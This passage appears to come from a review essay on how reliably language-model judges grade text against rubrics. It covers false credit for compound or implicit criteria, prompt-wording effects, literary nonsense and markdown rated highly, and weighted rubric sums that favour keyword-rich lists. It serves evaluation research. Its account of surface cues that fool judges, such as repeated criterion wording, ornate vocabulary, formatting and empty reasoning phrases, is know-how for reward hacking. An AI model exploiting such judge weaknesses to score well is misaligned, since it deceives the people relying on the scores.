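Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits from their four training runs, one for each pairing of field and training judge. For each case, they gave GPT-5.4 the criterion, the training judge's explanation for giving credit and the panel's three explanations for refusing it. GPT-5.4 wrote one sentence on why the training judge had failed, without mentioning the medical or scientific content. The researchers grouped these sentences into failure types, and a smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, assigned each case to a type.

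In 36.0% of cases, the training judge counted a compound criterion as met when the text met only part of it. In 34.6%, it treated an unstated point as stated. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted a related topic or concept in place of the precise claim. Each type has two subtypes, shown here with invented criteria and texts for the warfarin question.

| Failure | Share | Criterion | Text that receives credit | What is missing |
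|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compound: one condition skipped | 32.9% | Says that ibuprofen irritates the stomach and weakens platelets | "Ibuprofen can irritate the stomach." | The effect on platelets |
| Compound: list too short | about 3% | Lists at least three warning signs of bleeding | "Watch for black stools and unusual bruising." | A third sign |
| Unstated: claim inferred | 17.9% | Tells the person not to take ibuprofen | "Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin." | The instruction itself |
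| Unstated: support missing | 16.6% | Recommends paracetamol, with a reason | "Paracetamol is the better choice." | The reason |
| Imprecise: concept replaced | about 8% | Recommends a test of how fast the blood clots | "Ask your doctor for a blood count." | The right test |
| Imprecise: topic only | 21.1% | Says that ibuprofen makes platelets less sticky | "With ibuprofen, platelets are an important factor." | Any claim about what happens to platelets |

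The topic-only failure is the most extreme case of giving credit for a named element. The generous judge made the same mistake about platelets in the listing answer. The other failures are less extreme because the text usually contains something true and useful. A reader who learns that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding may well decide to avoid it, and a doctor might forgive the missing instruction, but none of these texts meets its criterion.

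The boundaries between the types are less firm than the percentages suggest. A case like "Recommends paracetamol, with a reason", where the reason is absent, could count as either unstated content or a compound criterion with one condition skipped. Those two subtypes make up almost half of all cases, so the near-even split among the three main types depends partly on how GPT-5.4-nano sorted them. GPT-5.4 was also on the panel, and its instructions treated the training judge as being at fault, which ruled out the conclusion that the panel had been too strict.

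The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, which also barely changed during training or between medicine and science. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the failures reflect basic limits of rubric verification rather than the weaknesses of a particular model. That may be right, but a simpler explanation is that all four runs used rubrics from the same collection and the same grading prompt. If many criteria join two conditions with "and", any judge that makes mistakes will often skip a condition. Repeating the analysis with rubrics written in another style would help separate these explanations. The cases are also less varied than their number suggests, because the researchers tested the generators repeatedly on the same 300 questions per field.

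Frontier judges make similar mistakes on other material. Peng and colleagues examined the errors of their strongest judges and found two main patterns, one of which was treating a criterion as fully met when the evidence was only fragmentary. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, made a typical error of this kind. The criterion required a table row to include a study's title, a statistical test and a measure of industry diversification, but the model passed a row that gave the market, the period and the main conclusion instead.

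The other pattern was adding requirements that the criterion didn't contain. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected an answer that described a filter for copied code because the answer never called the filter a necessary safeguard. Mahmoud and colleagues' taxonomy doesn't include this kind of error because they collected only cases where a judge gave credit wrongly. The same model can also be stricter on some tasks than on others. GPT-5.4 often turned optional conditions into requirements when it judged coding records, but it tended to accept partial reasoning and near matches in research reports.

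### How the grading prompt sets the standard

The grading prompt partly determines whether a verdict is an error. The default prompt in *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for rubric grading, allows a text to satisfy a criterion implicitly, for example through context or tone, so a judge could reasonably credit "ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin" as advice not to take ibuprofen. The prompt in *Not All Criteria Matter* requires the response to satisfy the criterion "clearly and completely" and counts partial satisfaction as 0, so the same text should fail.

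Mahmoud and colleagues' prompt has no rule on whether judges should credit implicit content. This gap most directly affects the 17.9% of false credits in which the training judge inferred the required claim and the panel refused to. Some of those credits might be acceptable under a more lenient prompt.

Mahmoud and colleagues' prompt also affects leniency through its rule that one example after "such as" or "including" is enough. The rule works for "Names signs of bleeding such as black stools, nosebleeds and bruising", where any one sign would show that the writer had the right idea. But a doctor who writes "Warns about serious bleeding, including bleeding in the stomach and the brain" may want both, and the rule lets a text pass with one. The panel followed the same rule, so a judge that applied it correctly would not disagree with the panel because of it. The judge gives false credit when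 it applies the rule to a list with no such phrase, and treats "black stools, nosebleeds and bruising" as examples when the criterion requires all three.

Telling a judge to be strict doesn't reliably make it strict. Mahmoud and colleagues instructed the judge to answer false if any part of a criterion was unmet, but the most common failure was still accepting a compound criterion when only part of it was met. In their ordinary prompt for research reports, Peng and colleagues also told the judge to answer no to partial coverage.

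Peng and colleagues tested additional instructions to the judge on six models, using a fifth of their benchmark. One instruction demanded that each criterion be explicitly and completely satisfied, and another told the judge to accept equivalent wording. On research reports, the strict instruction lowered balanced accuracy for four of the six models, by 2.5 to 4.0 points. On coding records, it raised balanced accuracy by 11.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 8.5 for GPT-OSS-120B, but lowered it by 9.2 for Kimi K2.6, a stronger judge. Strict wording can help a judge that gives credit too easily, but it can also make a more careful one reject good work. The sizes of these changes are uncertain because the coding sample had about 170 criteria, of which probably only about 30 were unmet, and changing a few verdicts on those would move the score noticeably.

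*Rubricon* (2026) also reports an effect of prompt wording. It tested four judge models with two prompts on more than 3,400 criteria that experts had also judged, and one prompt generally brought the models closer to the experts. Chance variation between runs was small compared with the errors in many of these studies. GPT-5 mini, the best of the four judges, agreed with itself on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs, and running a judge this consistent again will mostly repeat its mistakes.

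Evaluators also choose how many criteria to put in one prompt. Mahmoud and colleagues sent the whole rubric at once, which saves money but makes the judge search the same text many times. When Peng and colleagues put four or five criteria in each request, every model they tested became less accurate on coding records, often by more than ten points. The effect on research reports was smaller and less consistent. Grouping criteria seems to have done little harm with the short answers Mahmoud and colleagues used, since marking each criterion separately changed agreement with the medical experts by less than 1.5 points.

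### When the wording of a criterion predicts the verdict

A judge's verdict should depend on both the criterion and the text. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested how well the criterion alone predicts the verdict. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judge answers from four generators against the HealthBench rubrics. They then trained PubMedBERT, a small classifier built for biomedical text, to predict the verdicts from the criteria without the answers. On criteria held out from training, its balanced accuracy was 80% to 88%, depending on the generator.

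This result doesn't show that the judge ignored the answers, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Almost any medical chatbot will advise seeing a doctor, but few will give the correct dose adjustment for a rare kidney disease, so a classifier could predict many correct verdicts without access to the answers. To address this problem, Bagaria and colleagues ran two further experiments in which they changed one input and held the others fixed.

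In one experiment, the researchers kept the criterion the same and changed the answer. Another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote one answer meant to meet the criterion and one meant to violate it, and the researchers inspected the pairs. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, correctly passed the first answer and failed the second in 37.7% of 493 pairs. It passed both in 21.7%, failed both in 22.7%, and reversed the verdicts in 17.8%. Coin tosses would get both verdicts right in 25% of pairs. Counting each answer separately, the judge was right about 60% of the time. Some of the answers may not have met or violated the criterion as intended, but this is still a very poor result for such a direct test.

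In the other experiment, Bagaria and colleagues kept the answer and had Mistral-7B reverse the meaning of the criterion. The verdict changed as expected in only 16.8% of 1,000 cases with answers from Gemma, and in 32.2% with answers from Llama. They treat every other case as a failure, but this is too harsh if the reversed criterion is an opposite claim and not a simple denial. For example, an answer that never mentions paracetamol meets neither "Advises taking paracetamol" nor the reversed version, "Advises against taking paracetamol", so the correct verdict is "not met" both times.

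Most of the unchanged verdicts were "not met". The judge gave that answer to both versions in 82.4% of the Gemma cases and 64.7% of the Llama cases. It answered "met" to both, which can almost never be correct, in only 0.8% and 3.1%. This judge was therefore not simply giving credit whenever the right topic appeared. It may have been defaulting to rejection, or many of the answers may have lacked the content that either version required.

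Bagaria and colleagues say that their findings don't come from limited model capacity, but they tested only one small judge. In Pan and colleagues' study, the same model reached 65.2% balanced accuracy on the easy set, while several larger models scored close to 90%. The reversal tests take few resources to run and are worth repeating on the judges that developers now use, but we can't infer much from these results about how those judges would do.

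The study also identifies words in the criteria that predict the judge's verdict. "Fail", "pass" and "not" appeared much more often in criteria that the judge marked as not met, and "should" appeared somewhat more often. "Justification" also strongly predicted a "not met" verdict, while verbs describing what a correct answer does predicted "met". Criteria marked as not met were longer on average, although the lengths overlapped a great deal.

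These patterns could mean that the judge reacts to negative wording, but they could also come from correct grading. HealthBench includes criteria for undesirable behaviour, such as failing to give a warning, and a good answer should get "not met" on those, so words like "fail" and "not" would predict the right verdict. Longer criteria often contain more conditions, so answers should miss them more often too. To test whether the wording itself changes the verdict, researchers would have to rephrase a criterion without changing its meaning, for example by replacing "fails to mention bleeding" with "omits bleeding", and have the judge mark the same answer again.

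## Why incoherent text can score well

Text that repeats the words of a criterion can mislead a judge that marks criteria. A judge asked only for overall quality has no such words to match, but it can still give credit for surface features of good writing, such as rich vocabulary, striking images and tidy headings, whether or not the text makes sense.

### Literary nonsense

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested how far this goes with OpenAI's GPT models. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, a story in The Star from the news agency AFP, describes the experiment. Heilig began with a plain scene of three short sentences, in which a man walks down a street in the rain and notices a surveillance camera. He asked the models to rate its literary quality out of 10, then tried many variations, adding words from categories such as the body,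 film noir and technical jargon.

The most extreme variations were almost pure nonsense. One drops the man, the street and the rain. It starts "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum", and later describes photons that whisper prayers. "Corpus" and "haemorrhaged" refer to the body, a cryptographic hash is a computer security tool, and the fluorescent hum would suit a noir film. Götterdämmerung is the twilight of the gods in Germanic myth, and the eschaton is the end of the world in theology.

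The models rated this text highly, and Heilig found that they consistently preferred nonsense. AFP doesn't report the ratings, so it's unclear how much higher the nonsense scored than the plain scene. The effect persisted through several updates, from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4, the newest model at the time.

Heilig also found this effect with the models' reasoning features switched on, which make a model work through intermediate steps before it answers. Those steps could show that nothing can bleed through a cryptographic hash, but they could equally produce a meaning for the phrase, perhaps that the hash stands for a state that watches its citizens. A model that treats the text as literature may be more likely to produce such a meaning.

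A judge that rates this passage highly as literature is less clearly wrong than one that labels random words highly relevant when a query is inserted into them. Poets break the rules of sense on purpose, and the plain scene is dull, so some readers might prefer the nonsense too. A fairer test would compare the nonsense with a coherent paragraph that uses the same exotic vocabulary. If the two scored about the same, the judge would be giving no credit for coherence.

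Heilig's test with arguments is easier to interpret. When he added nonsense to an argument, GPT sometimes rated it higher and sometimes lower. A lower rating is defensible because gibberish makes the argument a worse piece of writing, but a higher rating is an error because a meaningless phrase can't support a conclusion.

Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025, and afterwards noticed GPT calling some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". He suspected that somebody at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognise them. His examples may instead have been in the model's training data, or the model may have described them well without having seen them before. Anyone who repeats the test should write new nonsense, because a model could rate a phrase it recognises sensibly and still overrate one it doesn't.

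### Whether people are any different

Henry Shevlin, associate director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, told AFP that nonsense of this kind can short-circuit an AI's judgement. But he wasn't sure humans are so different, and he expects almost any form of intelligence to have blind spots. He worried about language models doing work with little human oversight, such as reviewing submissions to academic journals.

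Human readers use similar cues. In *Results of a Single Blind Literary Taste Test* (2020), participants judged how literary short, anonymous passages from novels were, and most often associated literary quality with elaborate, sophisticated language. Several participants relied on a surface feature, calling a passage by the novelist Den Tex non-literary because it mentioned a football player. However, the participants complained that the passages were too short to judge properly.

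Labeling a passage as human-written can make both people and models prefer it. In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in many styles, and versions written by GPT-4. They showed these to 556 people and 13 models with no labels, correct labels, or the labels "human" and "AI" swapped. Attributing a passage to a human author raised preference by 13.7 percentage points among people and by 34.3 among models, two and a half times as much.

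Neither study tested people on anything like Heilig's nonsense, so Shevlin's comparison is well supported for ordinary literary cues but untested for gibberish. Averaging many readers' ratings also partly cancels their disagreements, whereas a single judge applies the same preference to every text it grades. Participants in the taste test, for example, often noticed the same unusual phrases but disagreed about whether these made a passage more literary.

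### Keeping the content and breaking the order

Heilig changed the words and the meaning together. To test coherence alone, an experimenter can take a good text, keep most of its content and disrupt the connections between its ideas. Suppose the experimenter moves the sentence "So a bleed is more likely to start and harder to stop" to the front of the explaining answer about warfarin. The answer keeps all its medical terms and still meets all five criteria in the rubric, but no reason comes before the "so".

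Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Help Me Write a Story*, did this on a larger scale. They took 326 short stories and made three damaged copies of each, giving about 1,300 texts including the originals. One copy had two neighbouring sentences swapped, and another had a sentence deleted. For the third, a program translated the story into German and back ten times, which sometimes changed the meaning. In one story, a family on holiday asks a stranger to take a photograph. With two sentences swapped, the photograph is the family's favourite before the stranger has agreed to take it. In the translated copy, the stranger's agreement becomes "You hesitated".

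Eight models then gave feedback on every story, with instructions to write that the text was "perfect as-is" if they found no problems. Only a quarter of the stories were undamaged, so a model that used this phrase at random would be right 25% of the time. Rashkin and colleagues report how often each model used the phrase and how often the story was undamaged when it did. These figures give a rough count of the damaged and undamaged stories each model approved.

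| Model | All stories called perfect | Share of these that were undamaged | Undamaged stories called perfect (approx.) | Damaged stories called perfect (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomz 176B | 26% | 25% | 26% | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 | 43% | 29% | 50% | 41% |
| GPT-4 | 25% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 52% | 15% | 4% |
| Gemma 27B | 3% | 46% | 6% | 2% |

Bloomz, an open model from 2022, approved damaged and undamaged stories equally often. GPT-4 could tell them apart to some extent but still approved about one damaged story in five. Gemini 1.5 Pro approved very few damaged stories, partly because it criticised nearly everything, including about 85% of the originals. All of these models are old, and the rates also depended on the prompt. When the prompt included two worked examples, one of them an original story labelled perfect, the models called stories perfect twice as often.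 When a prompt challenged them to find the one problem in the text, they still called 20% of the stories perfect, and about 69% of those were damaged.

A model can criticise a damaged story without finding the damage. For example, it might suggest livelier characters when the events are in the wrong order. Rashkin and colleagues had three people check each of 1,920 pieces of feedback. The suggestions were mostly correct, but the models often missed the biggest problem and commented on smaller ones.

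Two annotators agreed only about 58% of the time on whether a story that a model had called perfect really was perfect. Some of the automatic damage was probably harmless, because many pairs of sentences can be swapped without confusing anyone. The table therefore overstates the models' errors somewhat.

### Which damage judges catch

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) avoided the problem of harmless damage by having students vet the texts. GPT-4-Turbo wrote answers to 500 prompts and then altered them in specified ways, and the students counted an error only if it deserved a lower score. This produced 1,884 damaged answers with 22 kinds of error, plus 516 harmless rewordings that should have kept their score. The rewordings expose judges that mark down every altered text.

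On average, the five judges missed the drop in quality in more than half of the damaged answers. They did poorly whether they scored one answer or compared two, but somewhat better when they had a reference answer.

The judges caught some kinds of damage far more often than others. In one set of results, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro caught most of the answers with damaged coherence. They missed most of the answers with errors of chronology, a category that includes the logical order of steps, and most of those with inconsistent tone or terminology. These judges could apparently recognise a text whose parts don't belong together, but often accepted the right parts in the wrong order. Each kind of damage was tested on only 71 to 91 answers. A change of tone may also deserve too small a deduction to show up on a coarse scale, but an illogical order is harder to dismiss as minor, particularly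 in instructions.

Judges also detect texts that stop too early. In Soumik's *Judging the Judges*, five judges from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta chose complete responses over truncated ones 88% to 100% of the time.

*What is Good?* (2026) tested damage to literary style using six degraded versions of each of five famous passages, including ones from Toni Morrison's *Beloved* and George Orwell's *1984*. Replacing sophisticated words with common ones, such as "spiteful" with "mean", lowered the score by only 0.41 points on average. Damaging the structure or the author's voice lowered it about ten times as much. This is evidence against the simplest reading of Heilig's results, that a judge adds points for each fancy word.

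This experiment is weaker evidence that judges care about coherence, because "structure" here means sentence complexity, and the damaged version breaks continuous prose into fragments. A judge can detect that in almost any sentence without following the story. The judges had probably also seen these passages many times in training, so a rewrite in neutral prose would look like a bad copy of a masterpiece. Heilig's plain scene has short, neutral sentences, much like the versions with damaged structure and voice, and its flat style may have lowered its score more than its ordinary vocabulary did.

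### A preference for formatting

Soumik also measured how strongly the five judges preferred one style to another, mainly by comparing plain prose with markdown, a simple notation for headings, bold text and bullet points. Style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, where 0 means no preference, and mostly favoured markdown. Position bias was at most 0.04. Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer responses, with length biases of 0.24 to 0.44, while GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones at −0.12.

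Formatting can make an unconnected text look organised. If the listing answer about warfarin put "Clotting", "Platelets" and "Stomach lining" in bold above three bullet points, it would look like a well-planned explanation without explaining anything more. Headings help people navigate a long answer, so some preference for them is reasonable. But a judge with a value near 0.76 may be rewarding the layout far beyond its use to a reader. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that judges have given credit even for empty reasoning phrases.

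### Cues learned from what people like

One explanation is that the markers usually accompany quality. Most writers who use rare words and vivid images well also write coherently, and people tend to like the result. A model trained on such texts and on people's ratings of them could learn to value the markers without learning that they add little to a text that makes no sense.

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for this. The researchers collected pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction from prompts, and used readers' votes to decide the better story in each pair. A simple model using only a few interpretable features, including introspection, emotional resonance and shifts of tone, predicted the winner 61.2% of the time. When the researchers read 50 pairs themselves, they found that some of the losing stories were incoherent,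 but this wasn't typical. The losers more often felt dry or lacked emotion.

Incoherent text can score well partly because of how the training pairs were selected. Fein and colleagues kept only stories with at least ten votes, and few people vote for gibberish. The pairs include many examples in which emotional writing wins but few in which incoherent writing loses, so a judge trained on them has little opportunity to learn that incoherence should outweigh style.

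Fein and colleagues tested this mechanism directly for length. In their original pairs, the preferred story was the longer one 65% of the time. A judge trained without correcting for this strongly preferred the longer story in most cases, exaggerating a moderate tendency in the data. The researchers then removed pairs until the longer story won only half the time. Nobody seems to have done the same for literary vocabulary. An experimenter could balance the training stories so that ornate language was equally common among winners and losers, then test the trained judge on Heilig's nonsense. Until someone does, it is a reasonable conjecture that the same mechanism explains why literary nonsense scores well.

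Even the best judges trained on these votes may have learned a limited idea of quality. They agreed with readers on 78% of pairs, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without special training. But when one of them ranked 64 model-written stories per prompt, people preferred the story it ranked highest to the one it ranked lowest only 56.4% of the time. The 64 stories may have been very similar, which would make any choice between them close to random. The judge may also have relied on features that distinguish good human stories but appear in nearly every model-written story.

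An older result fits less well. Judges can favour text that is familiar, in the sense of being easy for a language model to predict. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

Here N is the number of words or pieces of words, and p is the probability a language model gives each one based on those before it. A perplexity of 8 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations.

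Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, compared GPT-4's ratings of news summaries with those of experts. Summaries that GPT-4 rated 5 out of 5 for coherence had an average perplexity of 5.34, compared with 6.36 for those the experts rated 5. For summaries rated 2, the averages were 8.15 for GPT-4 and 6.80 for the experts. Predictable, low-perplexity summaries may be easier to follow, and the experts' ratings also fell slightly as perplexity rose, but GPT-4's fell much more steeply. GPT-4 also gave higher coherence scores to summaries of predictable articles, while the experts' scores hardly depended on the article.

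Heilig's phrases are extremely unpredictable, so a general preference for familiar text should have lowered their scores. The most likely explanation for the conflicting results is that asking a judge to rate literary quality encourages it to reward unusual language, while asking it to rate a news summary does not. The studies also used different models, and nobody has measured both effects in the same model.

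### Checking one place or the whole text

Another explanation is that a local cue is easier to verify than a relation across a text. A judge can recognise a striking metaphor from a few words, but it has to work out what each step requires and compare that with what came earlier to find that two steps are in the wrong order. The chronology errors that judges missed in Doddapaneni and colleagues' study fit this explanation, as does the case in which GPT-5.4 gave a set of software tests a pass after finding some that met the criterion, without considering the others.

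However, the judges in Doddapaneni and colleagues' study also had trouble with spelling and grammar, which are among the most local errors. Some judges left the score unchanged even though they described an error correctly in their explanation, so the difficulty of checking doesn't account for those scores. Leaving the score unchanged may be defensible for a single spelling mistake in a long answer, but it usually isn't when steps are in the wrong order.

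If the main difficulty were connecting distant parts of a text, reasoning before the verdict should help, but it didn't remove the effect in Heilig's tests. Fein and colleagues found that training a judge to write out its reasoning before choosing a story lowered its agreement with readers to 72%. However, the judge learned this reasoning from GPT-4.1's explanations, which may have been poor, and readers' votes depend on taste as well as coherence. Verdicts were right noticeably more often when the judge's explanation discussed the plot, but most other features of the explanations made little difference.

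None of these experiments varied the distance between the related parts while keeping the error the same. An experimenter could place the same contradiction in neighbouring sentences in one copy of a text and ten paragraphs apart in another. If judges missed the distant contradiction much more often, that would directly support this explanation. The current evidence shows that judges miss some relations, but not that distance or complexity is the reason.

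### Missing pieces and missing connections

Language models may also notice what is present better than what is absent. *AbsenceBench* (2025) is subtitled *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*. This weakness would explain why the listing answer can do well, since a judge could find every noun in it but overlook the advice it fails to give. Judges of medical answers could have the same problem. When judges and clinicians in DeLucia and colleagues' study agreed that something important was missing, they often identified different omissions.

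In Soumik's truncation test, the judges nearly always preferred the complete response, so the weakness has limits. But it helped the judges that a response that breaks off in the middle often looks unfinished, and that the complete version beside it showed exactly what was missing. A judge that scores one text alone has to infer what a better answer would contain. This may be one reason the judges in Doddapaneni and colleagues' study did better with a reference answer, though a reference also helps with errors of fact.

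Heilig's nonsense lacks connections between its phrases rather than a passage that someone deleted, so a failure to spot deleted passages is only indirect evidence that models overlook missing connections. Researchers could test this more directly by taking two copies of a text, removing from one a sentence that only adds detail and from the other a sentence that holds the argument together, and comparing how far judges' scores fall.

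### Asking for coherence by name

If judges often detect a problem without deducting for it, asking for a separate coherence score may help, but it works less well when the judge gives several scores in one reply. Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 rate news summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, in that order. Its coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human scores. The two scores ought to differ fairly often, because a summary can be readable but misreport the article, or get every fact right in a jumbled order.

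Stureborg and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already given, in this case the judge's own earlier score. In a further experiment with GPT-3.5, they moved coherence to different places in the list. Its rank correlation with expert scores was 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.359 when it came third, and 0.368 when it came fourth. The drop is small, the agreement was already weak, and both models are now old. Still, a judge that has just given a text 9 for style may be more likely to give it a high mark for coherence too, and requesting the coherence score first, or in a separate prompt, is an easy precaution.

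## How adding up criteria undervalues the whole text

Even if a judge marks every criterion correctly, a program still has to combine the marks into one number, and the worse of two texts can score higher.

The usual method is a weighted sum. Mahmoud and colleagues write it like this:

R = [ Σ₊ wₖgₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) ] / Σ |wₖ|

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. The first sum covers criteria with positive weights, which describe things the text should do. The second covers criteria with negative weights, which describe faults, and the text earns |wₖ| for each fault it avoids. Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1, so questions with long and short rubrics count equally.

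A false statement lowers the score by the same amount whether the rubric lists "contains a false statement" with weight −2 or "contains no false statement" with weight +2. Mahmoud and colleagues' training rubrics have only positive weights, so they can include a fault only in the second form, as something the text avoids.

### Nine things to include and one to avoid

An invented rubric has nine presence criteria of weight 1, each requiring a fact or piece of advice, and one absence criterion of weight w, "contains no false statement". A coherent answer meets six of the nine presence criteria and makes no false statements, while a list meets all nine but makes some.

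| | Coherent answer | List |
|---|---|---|
| Presence criteria met | 6 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| "Contains no false statement" | met | not met |
| Score if w = 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Score if w = 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Score if w = 5 | 0.79 | 0.64 |

Both scores have the same denominator, 9 + w, so the coherent answer wins only if 6 + w is greater than 9, that is, if w is greater than 3. The threshold is 3 because the list meets three more presence criteria than the coherent answer does. If the coherent answer had met eight of them, any w above 1 would have been enough.

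The absence criterion is also all or nothing. A list with one false claim and a list with ten both score 0.90 at w = 1, so once a text contains an error, further errors don't lower its score. Further claims can still raise the score if they happen to match a criterion.

This rubric doesn't measure coherence. The coherent answer can win only because the list contains errors. If every item in the list were true, the list would score a perfect 1 for any value of w, even if a reader couldn't use it.

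A very large w causes a different problem, because an empty answer contains no false statements either. It scores w / (9 + w), which is more than the list gets once w exceeds 9. HealthBench avoids this by subtracting points for faults and putting only the positive points in the denominator. An empty answer then gets 0, the coherent answer gets 6/9 and the list gets (9 − w)/9. For the coherent answer to beat the list, w must still exceed 3, because the two formulas rank texts in the same order on any single question. But the scores can be very different. Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues' model scored 0.212 on HealthBench with the benchmark's own formula and 0.474 when they gave credit for avoided faults.

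A weighted sum also values each criterion separately, regardless of the rest of the text. Suppose "Advises against taking ibuprofen" is added to the five warfarin criteria, and all six have the same weight. One answer explains the bleeding risk, the platelets and the stomach lining, names paracetamol as an alternative, and recommends asking a pharmacist, but concludes that a single ibuprofen tablet is fine. It meets five of the six criteria. Another answer reads, "Don't take ibuprofen with warfarin. Take paracetamol, and check the dose with your pharmacist." It meets three. Any doctor would prefer the second answer, because the wrong conclusion makes the first one dangerous despite its correct facts, but the sum counts that conclusion as only one missed criterion.

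### Where the weight lies in real rubrics

These examples would matter little if real rubrics put most of their weight on avoiding faults. To check, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria, from the rubrics of 500 questions, by what the judge has to look for. They did the same for HealthBench. The examples below are invented, and the percentages are shares of total weight.

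| Kind of criterion | Example | Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a topic | Discusses the risk of bleeding | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| Lists items | Lists three warning signs of bleeding | 17.9% | 12.6% |
| Makes a specific claim | States that ibuprofen makes platelets less sticky | 49.4% | 31.6% |
| Gives a safety disclaimer | Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist | 8.4% | 18.6% |
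| Has a certain style | Uses language that a layperson can follow | 11.3% | 8.6% |
| **All presence criteria** | | **90.2%** | **76.1%** |
| Is factually correct | Contains no medically false statement | 3.6% | 7.8% |
| Avoids something specific | Does not invent a maximum dose | 5.0% | 14.7% |
| **All absence criteria** | | **8.6%** | **22.5%** |
| Other | | 1.1% | 1.4% |

In the invented rubric, w = 1 gives the absence criterion 10% of the weight, close to the 8.6% in the rubrics Mahmoud and colleagues used. The coherent answer scores higher than the list only if w exceeds 3, which is 25% of the weight. Even with w set to match HealthBench's shares (about 2.7), the list still scores higher, 0.77 to 0.74.

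This is only an illustration, since individual rubrics vary around these averages and the gap of three criteria was arbitrary. Real rubrics may penalize bad answers even less than the comparison suggests. HealthBench divides its absence weight among many specific faults, and a bad answer will usually have only some of them, so it would lose less than the full 22.5%.

The presence share includes more than credit for using the right words. Criteria that ask only for a topic make up 3.3% of the weight. The largest group asks for a specific claim, which somebody chose because it is true, so a judge that marks it correctly is rewarding a correct statement. Some of these claims include a little reasoning. One of Mahmoud and colleagues' examples requires the answer to state how two changes in the blood during pregnancy differ and what this leads to. These rubrics mostly lack a penalty for other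 content in the answer, such as false claims that no criterion anticipated or unnecessary paragraphs.

The sorting of criteria is also rough. Mahmoud and colleagues' example of a style criterion from HealthBench is a statement that non-professionals have low health literacy, which doesn't look like a check of style. A criterion about plain language counts as a presence criterion, although it concerns the whole text. Mistakes like these could shift the shares by a few points, but they are unlikely to reverse a ratio of ten to one.

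### Why contents are easier to list than faults

A good answer to a question contains a limited number of things, and a rubric writer can usually name most of them, but there is no limit to the ways an answer can go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues mention answers that are misleading, bloated, tangential, overconfident or subtly false, and each of these can take many forms. For the warfarin question, a doctor could list five useful points in a minute, but would be unlikely to think of a criterion against claiming that coated ibuprofen tablets are safe with warfarin until an answer made that claim.

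Automatic rubric writing probably makes the imbalance worse. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model turn a reference answer into 7 to 20 criteria. A reference answer shows the model what a good text includes but gives little information about how bad ones fail. They did ask for "pitfall" criteria, which describe common mistakes. Each pitfall had a weight of 0.9, compared with 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. Pitfalls made up 13.1% of their medical criteria and 14.5% of their science criteria, or about 16% and 18% by weight.

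An answer can avoid some of these pitfalls just by adding content. In one published example, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The pitfall is giving the full amount without mentioning that risk, so an answer can avoid it by adding a sentence.

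The wording of this pitfall can decide which answer wins. Suppose one answer calculates a dose of 780 mEq from the patient's data and recommends giving all of it. Under Gunjal and colleagues' weights, it earns 1.0 for the calculation and 0.7 for using the data. Another answer gives no calculation, but recommends 150 mEq and explains why only a partial correction is safe at first. It also earns 1.0 and 0.7, so the two are tied before the pitfall is counted.

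Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase pitfalls positively, so that meeting one is good, but this pitfall describes the mistake itself. If the program treats it as a mistake, the safer answer wins 0.49 to 0.32. If the program adds 0.9 whenever the judge marks the criterion as met, the answer with the risky dose wins by the same margin. In both cases, the judge marks every criterion correctly.

A model trained with the full rubrics scored 37.2% on a held-out part of HealthBench, and so did one trained without the pitfall criteria. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that language models may be bad at writing these criteria, because anticipating which mistakes will be common or serious often takes human intuition and expertise. The choice of test may also be a reason, since HealthBench gives more than three quarters of its weight to presence criteria and is therefore not very sensitive to the improvements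 that good pitfall criteria would produce.

In the same set of experiments, removing each criterion's importance label raised the score to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. The rise is probably noise, since Gunjal and colleagues report 35.9% elsewhere for what appears to be the same setup as the 37.2% run. Differences of one or two points therefore don't mean much.

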